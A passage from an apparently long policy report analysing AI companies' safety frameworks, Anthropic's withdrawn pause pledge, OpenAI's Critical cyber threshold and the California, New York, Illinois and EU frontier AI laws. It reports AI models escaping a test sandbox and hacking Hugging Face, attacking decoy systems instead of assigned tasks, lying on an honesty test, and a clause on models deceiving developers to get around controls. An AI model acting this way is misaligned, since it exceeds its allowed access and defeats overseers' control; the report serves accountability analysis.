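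The scorer found that no voluntary text reached 3, but the scale makes this almost inevitable because voluntary texts rarely come with enforcement. More surprisingly, company policies scored higher than the AI Act on some of the risks that worry AI safety researchers most. Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 for keeping AI aligned and under control, while the AI Act averaged 1.3. The company policies scored very low on economic risks, with averages of 0.3 for Anthropic and 0 for Google DeepMind. On a separate group of risks that includes the concentration of AI development in a few laboratories, they averaged 1.3 and 1.0. Those scores still represent little more than a mention, and companies have little reason to write rules against their own market power.

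### The same companies in different studies

Four companies appear in all three of the larger studies, and several more appear in two.

| Company | White House commitments | Framework criteria | Index grade for framework | Index overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not included | Not included |
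| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not included | Not included |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not included | Not included |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not included | Not included |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | F |

The studies rank the companies in a similar order. OpenAI and Anthropic are the top two in both percentage columns and in the index. For the eight companies with both percentages, the rank correlation is about 0.86, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is some evidence that the scores measure something real, even if it is only how much a company writes about safety.

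The index and the framework study are not fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. Similar results for frameworks are therefore weaker confirmation than they would be if the two teams had worked separately.

The scores differ enormously because the scorers used different standards. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had taken some constructive step that fitted its promise, while Stelling and colleagues asked how close a company's framework came to the risk management of a nuclear plant or an airline. OpenAI could therefore do well on one and badly on the other, and neither percentage measures how likely its models are to be safe.

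The contrast is even sharper with the forum exercise, which gave Anthropic's policy 2.3 out of 3 (77 per cent) on alignment and control, while Stelling and colleagues gave an earlier or identical version 34 per cent overall. Google DeepMind's framework matched Anthropic's in the forum exercise but scored 14 points lower in the framework study. The forum exercise's scale has only four steps, so it can't separate a well-drafted provision from a poor one.

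Meta and Google DeepMind change places depending on what people count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework describes specific ways in which a disaster could happen, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". In the index, Google DeepMind leads overall by 2.01 to 1.32, partly on the strength of its safety research. But the one-point lead is too small to matter. If the 65 criteria had equal weight, raising a company from 25 to 50 per cent on one of them would add

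25 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.4 points

to its total, so three slightly more generous judgements for Google DeepMind would have reversed the order.

### Good documents and bad conduct

Published documents are a poor guide to how a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues assumed that companies would do what their frameworks said, so breaking a commitment did not lower a company's score. They give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. A careful company with a short framework could also score lower than a careless company with a well-written one.

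All these scorers reward disclosure to some extent. This can be useful, since outsiders cannot check a promise they haven't seen, but it also means that the easiest way to a better score is often to publish another document. A company could gain points by adding a precise threshold to its framework, even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not detect this problem, because they checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good.

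The index comes closer to measuring what companies do, since its reviewers consider lawsuits, accidents and investigative journalism. But the institute can't verify most of what the companies report, so it has to assume that it is true. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence up to 3 June. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. The grade was only a C+, and one accident doesn't prove it wrong, but readers would have been badly misled if they took first place to mean that OpenAI had its tests under control.

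An audit like the one Alaga and colleagues suggested could deal with part of this problem. For example, the METR employees working inside Anthropic could compare each promise in the company's framework with internal records. They would then not have to treat a missing blog post as a broken promise, or a well-written one as proof that a promise was kept. None of the scorers in these studies had that kind of access.

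## Do specific commitments hold when keeping them is costly?

A promise is easier to judge once it becomes hard to keep. Three cases from 2026 can be judged this way because Anthropic and OpenAI had published their promises beforehand. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before it ever had to pause. OpenAI slowed work on a model that it thought might be very dangerous, but decided for itself how much work to stop and when to restart. In the third case, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what it had promised.

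### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y before going on". A complete one has five parts. The table gives an example of each from the rules on cyberattacks in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Part | What it settles | OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which ability could do serious harm | Breaking into computer systems |
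| Test | How the company looks for that ability | Automated tests, followed if necessary by trials with experts |
| Threshold | How much ability is too much | "High" if the model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks; "Critical" if it can attack well-defended systems in new ways on its own |
| Safeguard | What the company must do before going on | At High, protect the model against theft and misuse; at Critical, halt development until it has set standards for that level |
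| Decision-maker | Who decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough | An internal advisory group recommends, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them |

If-then commitments suit dangers that nobody can study yet, because a company can make them before any dangerous model exists. They are easy to make because they require little of the company until its models get close to the threshold. By then, the company often has the most to lose by stopping.

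Anthropic published the first prominent policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It loosely modelled the policy's "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) on the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3 was a stricter set of safeguards than ASL-2, for more capable models. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

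At the AI Seoul Summit the same month, 16 companies jointly committed to the practice by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, set its own thresholds for severe risks, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

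xAI, one of the signers, published its full framework in August 2025, six months late. It said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts by itself, as coding agents do. Because the limit was a number, anyone could see that xAI had exceeded it, but nobody outside the company could stop the release.

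Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubted the whole approach before most of these frameworks existed. The British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies for the Bletchley summit, and he reviewed six of the replies in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. He complained that even the most conscientious companies gave only "vague conditions under which they'll stop scaling". He also thought companies should hold back from building stronger systems unless they could give a reason to go on, whereas they planned to continue unless something stopped them.

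Soares gave the companies some credit for naming any conditions at all. But he asked what would happen if the tests showed that a company couldn't safely continue while other research groups were close behind, a question Anthropic answered in 2026.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In a post explaining the 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined the safeguards it would need soon (ASL-3) in detail but had intentionally left those for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. Soares was therefore right about the levels at which a pause was most likely.

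The pledge itself was much clearer. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its 2023 reply to the British government, Anthropic said it would pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures, and called this pledge perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy. The promise remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company described as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also treats the original policy as a commitment to pause.

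Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include something like the old standard, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Up to version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
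| When Anthropic promises to delay | Whenever it lacks adequate safeguards | If it has a significant lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its closest competitors have strong safety measures that it cannot match |
| If careless rivals carry on | It must still delay, unless it amends the policy | It may continue |
| Plans for future safeguards | Required safeguards for each level, mostly blank above ASL-3 | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |

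The remaining promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Even with exact figures, this definition was ambiguous. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant doubling the growth of AI capabilities, but that readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity.

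It will also be hard to tell when the promises apply. Anthropic has to delay because it is ahead only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and it may stop delaying when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. American laboratories are usually close behind one another, so the company may seldom be far enough ahead. It has to delay because its competitors are safer only if it has strong evidence about the safety measures of every competitor with a similar model. Anthropic concedes it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met, and outsiders will usually know even less.

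One of several reasons Anthropic gave for the change was that its tests had not settled how dangerous its models were. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models become available before the studies finish.

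The other reasons were about acting alone. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act, but politicians had put competitiveness and growth first. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement. The research organisation RAND had said that a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

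Anthropic deserves some credit for that last point, because a lenient definition would have hidden the retreat. But most of these reasons concern what Anthropic would lose by keeping the pledge and how little it would achieve by pausing alone. Anthropic did not claim that the risks had turned out to be smaller than it had thought. The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the extreme case in the Seoul commitments, although Anthropic could reply that it was free to choose its own thresholds.

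Gallagher agrees with much of Anthropic's diagnosis and thinks the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not accept commitments that reduced their returns.

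According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but the staff who interpret a test know what the consequences of the result would be. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Severe consequences give a threshold more force, but they also give the company a stronger reason to find that no model has reached it.

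Anthropic did keep the parts of the policy that it found manageable. To meet ASL-3, it developed programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and it put the new safeguards into use in May 2025 at what it says was a reasonable cost. The same month, it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it was coming into use.

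Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the pledge. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it delayed training its next model. A company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders then have no earlier commitment to check against when judging whether it paused soon enough or for long enough.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold and Astra

OpenAI kept its promise to halt at a certain level of danger, so the test there was whether it would apply the promise. Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

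- It can, without human help, find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems and build working ways to exploit them.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for Critical models. On its own, this condition is weak, because a company can specify a standard much faster than it can meet one. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but gives no figure for what is sufficient. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

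Outsiders thought OpenAI had reached that point in July 2026, when two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several people who thought the models looked Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the framework pointed that way. But he acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the flaws used in the attack might not have been of the most severe kind.

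The other condition does not mention severity, so OpenAI could not have used that phrase to escape it. Somebody would still have had to decide whether the attack was new and whether Hugging Face was well defended. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It later said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The first model it rated Critical was Astra, which had no part in the attack.

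| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July hack | Paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools with internet access, and paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work with Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold, while smaller runs continued |
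| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring system alone needed roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

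But OpenAI never halted all development of Astra, and whether it should have depends on when the duty to halt began. In its announcement of 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but it had not concluded that it was. Six months earlier, it had been stricter about High, a less dangerous level. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model was High. If OpenAI had applied the same rule to Astra, the duty to halt would have begun on 7 August.

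The formal designation came 25 days later, after OpenAI had put new safeguards in place and restarted the large run. By OpenAI's account, Astra was therefore never officially Critical without the safeguards it needed. This doesn't prove that OpenAI delayed the designation on purpose, because it was still gathering evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra broke out of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, using previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI itself chose the tests and the dates of both the designation and the restart.

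When OpenAI released Astra in September, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version that refuses harmful requests, with monitors that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

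OpenAI also published some test results. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and planted decoy systems that they could attack instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

These are large improvements, but readers can't tell from them whether OpenAI met its own standard. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, although other filters might have caught those requests. The framework doesn't set a maximum acceptable rate, so OpenAI's leaders decide what is acceptable after seeing the results and knowing what they would lose by delaying further.

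The framework probably affected OpenAI's conduct. It gave the company a name for the danger and a reason to announce it publicly, and it let critics ask why the earlier models had not reached the same level. It is less clear that the framework caused the pauses. OpenAI says it first stopped some of its frontier training after the attack on Hugging Face, before it had published any suspicion that Astra was Critical.

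### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework had already caused an argument in February, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards that its framework required at that level. The complaint also raised a legal question, because California now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied.

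The argument depended on a few words in one table. In the safeguards column, OpenAI had written that a model at the High level needs protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. In the next column, which describes the risk, it had written that models able to get around its controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for a serious cyberattack.

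OpenAI said it had always meant the safeguards to apply only to models with both abilities. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that, from reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that two other critics, Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reached the same conclusion.

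The critics' reading is more natural, since a reader would look for a duty in the column for safeguards. But OpenAI's reading has some support, because OpenAI listed a report on misalignment safeguards in a separate table as a potential response to long-range autonomy in models that are High or Critical in any area. This suggests that it connected the two.

People disagreed much less about what OpenAI had done than about what the wording required. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it checked its internal models' activity only afterwards, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. If the critics were right about the wording, OpenAI had not met the requirement. The commitment failed the two-outsiders test almost entirely because of its wording, since people who largely agreed about the facts still disagreed about whether the company had kept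 its promise.

OpenAI's reading also created a measurement problem, because the company had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, but relied on substitute measures and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks by itself. The system card also describes tests by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. These tests do not show that the model can carry out a whole attack without direction, but they make it harder to assume that it lacks long-range autonomy.

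OpenAI assumed that the model had a High level of hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not properly measure it. The first assumption brought in safeguards against misuse that OpenAI was ready to apply. Assuming that the model had long-range autonomy would have required protections that OpenAI did not yet have.

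The question came up again after the Hugging Face attack, because the models reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was no longer in doubt. In August, OpenAI said its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training, and had not covered every use of models with tools. This shows that the disputed wording concerned a real danger, but not that the February safeguards would have prevented the attack.

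Google had a similar dispute a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Its framework requires new safety tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A new version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said that the older safety tests applied because the mode ran on the older model, then said it had done additional tests. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, Gallagher suspected that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Almost anyone would call the increase material, but a company can still dispute which model a rule covers.

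### When revising a policy is good practice

Companies reply that they should change a safety policy when they learn something new. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document". The latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions published by July 2026, five of them that year.

Some of the changes support this defence. After the first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It extended the interval between full tests from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had made teams rush. The longer interval is a weaker requirement but may produce better tests. Other changes made the policy stricter. The version that dropped the pledge to pause also introduced risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In April 2026, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose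 the company's directors, to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers.

Karnofsky, writing for himself and not the company, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke no promise. He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thinks people had wrongly come to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Anthropic had never given anyone outside the company the power to refuse a change to its policy.

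OpenAI had similarly warned in its framework that it could weaken its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI would have to announce it and remain more protective than the other developer.

Karnofsky is probably right about the small print, but that makes the original pledge much less valuable. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are careless and pausing would hurt the company, and those are the conditions in which Anthropic had reserved the right to withdraw it. A company has the strongest case for revising its promise when it has learned something about the danger or about its tests. The case is weaker when the main change is in its rivals' behaviour, since competition was the reason for wanting a firm promise.

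The cases also show that whether a commitment holds depends heavily on who may change or interpret its text. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, decided what it meant, and published its interpretation on the day it released the model. Gallagher contrasts this with American accounting, where a board separate from the companies writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that board.

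An AI company could give up some of this control before any such body exists. Anthropic does not have to publish a new version of its policy before the day it takes effect. If it promised to publish any weaker version six months in advance, it could still correct its mistakes, but it could not remove a safeguard just before releasing a model that needed it.

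## What changes when a proposal is written as a law or treaty?

The drafters of a statute have to settle questions that a company can leave for later in its own safety framework, because the company can revise its framework itself, while only a legislature can change a statute. "Developers should report serious incidents" is enough for an open letter, but the drafters of a law also have to decide which developers it covers, what makes an incident serious, which office receives the report, how many days a company has to send it, and what happens if it doesn't.

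### Four laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws share a core template. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* has the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as California's law: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

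| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25, or designation by the European Commission |
| Yearly revenue, for the main duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | No minimum |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
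| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
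| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Because these laws define exactly whom they cover, critics can identify which developers they miss. The main duties in all three states do not apply to a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing, however powerful its model. California's expert group had warned against thresholds based on developer size, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small firm with an influential model. New York nevertheless moved towards California's approach. Its legislators replaced a definition of large developers based on compute with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

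The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold after considering, for example, whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. This discretion makes it easier to catch a dangerous small model, but harder for a developer to know in advance whether the duties will apply.

The fines differ far more than the thresholds. For the same breach, a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million in Europe but at most $1 million in California. If it expects a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, California's fine outweighs the gain from a breach only when that gain is below $500,000. California's legislators also didn't specify whether a breach that lasts a month counts as one violation or thirty.

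### When the clock starts

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline may not be much stricter than California's 15-day one, because the two periods can start at different times. In California the period starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York it starts when somebody has "made or reached the determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the signing memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Suppose engineers notice something wrong on 1 March and their managers conclude on 25 March that it was a critical safety incident. The New York report would be due by 28 March. The California report would be due by 16 March, unless the company could persuade a court that it discovered the incident only when its managers reached their conclusion.

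The definition of an incident matters even more. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal a frontier model without triggering this duty if nobody was hurt.

The same problem arises with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. No injuries have been reported. The attack might still count under another clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the clause exempts behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a hacking test fits the exemption. California's lawyers could reply that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not an escape from the sandbox.

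Legislators narrowed this definition in response to opponents' concerns, limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. At least anyone can read the definition and see what it leaves out. If the law had covered "serious incidents" without defining them, people might have assumed that it covered stolen model weights.

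### Who decides what "reasonable" means

Even a detailed statute contains terms that are open to interpretation. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. Developers must review their frameworks every year and update them "as appropriate". They must also describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a term the statute does not define by number of users or hours.

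The company is the first to decide what each of these open words means. The words are standards in Kaplow's sense, so they mean little until somebody rules on them. Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty under these provisions, so a judge will interpret them only if the Attorney General thinks a case is worth bringing. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so there may not be many cases.

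Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. It could, for instance, publish examples of incidents that companies must report. In Europe, the Commission relies partly on a code of practice that independent experts drafted with companies and other groups. The code turns the requirement to report incidents "without undue delay" into deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in another way.

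Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it cannot change them itself. It must aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", which is close to the two-outsiders test.

### Holding a company to its own framework

The most important question SB 53 leaves open is what standards a safety framework has to meet. The framework must cover ten subjects, but according to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so what the law forbids depends on what the company has written.

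A law that holds companies to their own safety promises gives them a reason to keep those promises vague, because a breach of a specific promise is easier to prove. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that takes over more than 10 of 50 test networks, and another promises "appropriate safeguards" wherever it judges the risk to be significant. Both then release a model that takes over 12. The Attorney General could prove the first company's breach with a single test report. To win against the second, the state would have to show that the company had judged the risk to be significant, or that no sensible person could call its safeguards appropriate.

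The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was an early example, because under California's law an argument about a few words in OpenAI's table became an argument about a possible violation. A company lawyer who followed it would probably advise vaguer wording next time. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because companies rewrite their frameworks for many reasons and few would admit to this one.

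Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't weaken a promise in secret. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic argued that without such a law, companies would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The law requires companies to publish something, but they can still publish less than their rivals.

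The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois tries to solve this with an annual compliance audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins describes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

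An audit will catch a company that ignores a clear promise, but if the promise is vague, the auditor has little to check. The Illinois law also has rules on publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and publication may help a little. An honest auditor who could not tell whether a company had kept a promise would have to report that, and the company might then prefer to make the promise clearer.

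Legislators could reduce vagueness by requiring each threshold in a company's framework to specify a test and a result. They could also impose some duties whatever the framework says. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, even if their own frameworks promise little.

Another Illinois bill would make the incentive worse. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), as Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If a short and vague protocol qualified, a company would get a lot of legal protection for very little work.

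### SB 1047 and what survived of it

SB 53 requires less than SB 1047, an earlier bill, also by Senator Scott Wiener, that California's legislature passed in 2024. Under SB 1047, developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train would have had to write a safety protocol before training and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had to check whether a customer meant to train a model above those thresholds.

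Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. His objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) were mostly about whom the bill covered. He thought that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, and he wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence about where the technology was going. He wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable", and did not ask for vaguer rules.

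thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that most of the safeguards in the bill amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and then following it. That part survived. Newsom appointed a group of experts, one of whose leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a vocal opponent of SB 1047 according to Fortune (2024). Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report, and legislators then narrowed the bill again before passing it.

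| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, earlier version (2025) | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yes, from 2030 | No |
| Who can change which companies it covers | A new state board | Attorney General | Legislature only |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

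The maximum fine for a first offence fell from $100 million to $1 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. The ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the duty to be able to shut a model down both disappeared.

The largest of these changes were to what companies had to do and what they would pay, which Newsom had hardly mentioned in his veto message. SB 53 kept the computing-power threshold he had objected to, and it mostly ignores how people use a model, which he had wanted the rules to depend on. SB 53 did follow an expert report, in line with his request for evidence.

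The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to specific terms in the text. They wanted a more flexible deadline than 15 days and at least 60 days to correct a breach before any penalty, and they complained that a paperwork error could lead to a $1 million fine. In the same letter they objected to vague wording, calling the terms that protect whistleblowers "inherently subjective" and asking for a bright line. Companies disliked both exact duties that might catch them and vague ones they could not predict, so less precise drafting would not have avoided opposition.

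Most of the cuts left the text as precise as before. A revenue threshold of $500 million is as exact as one of $100 million, and a fine of $1 million is as exact as one of $10 million. Opponents got a law that required less and gave outsiders less power. SB 1047 was much more demanding than SB 53 and, in places, more specific, so we can't tell from its defeat which difference mattered more.

A detailed clause can also be reused after it is dropped. SB 53's audits would have begun only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California dropped the audits in September 2025, but drafters in Illinois could still start from its clause. Ten months later, Illinois adopted yearly audits from 2028 after a 110–0 House vote, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*.

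### Three bills in the Senate

The state laws matter more because Congress has passed nothing comparable. In September 2026 senators tried several approaches.

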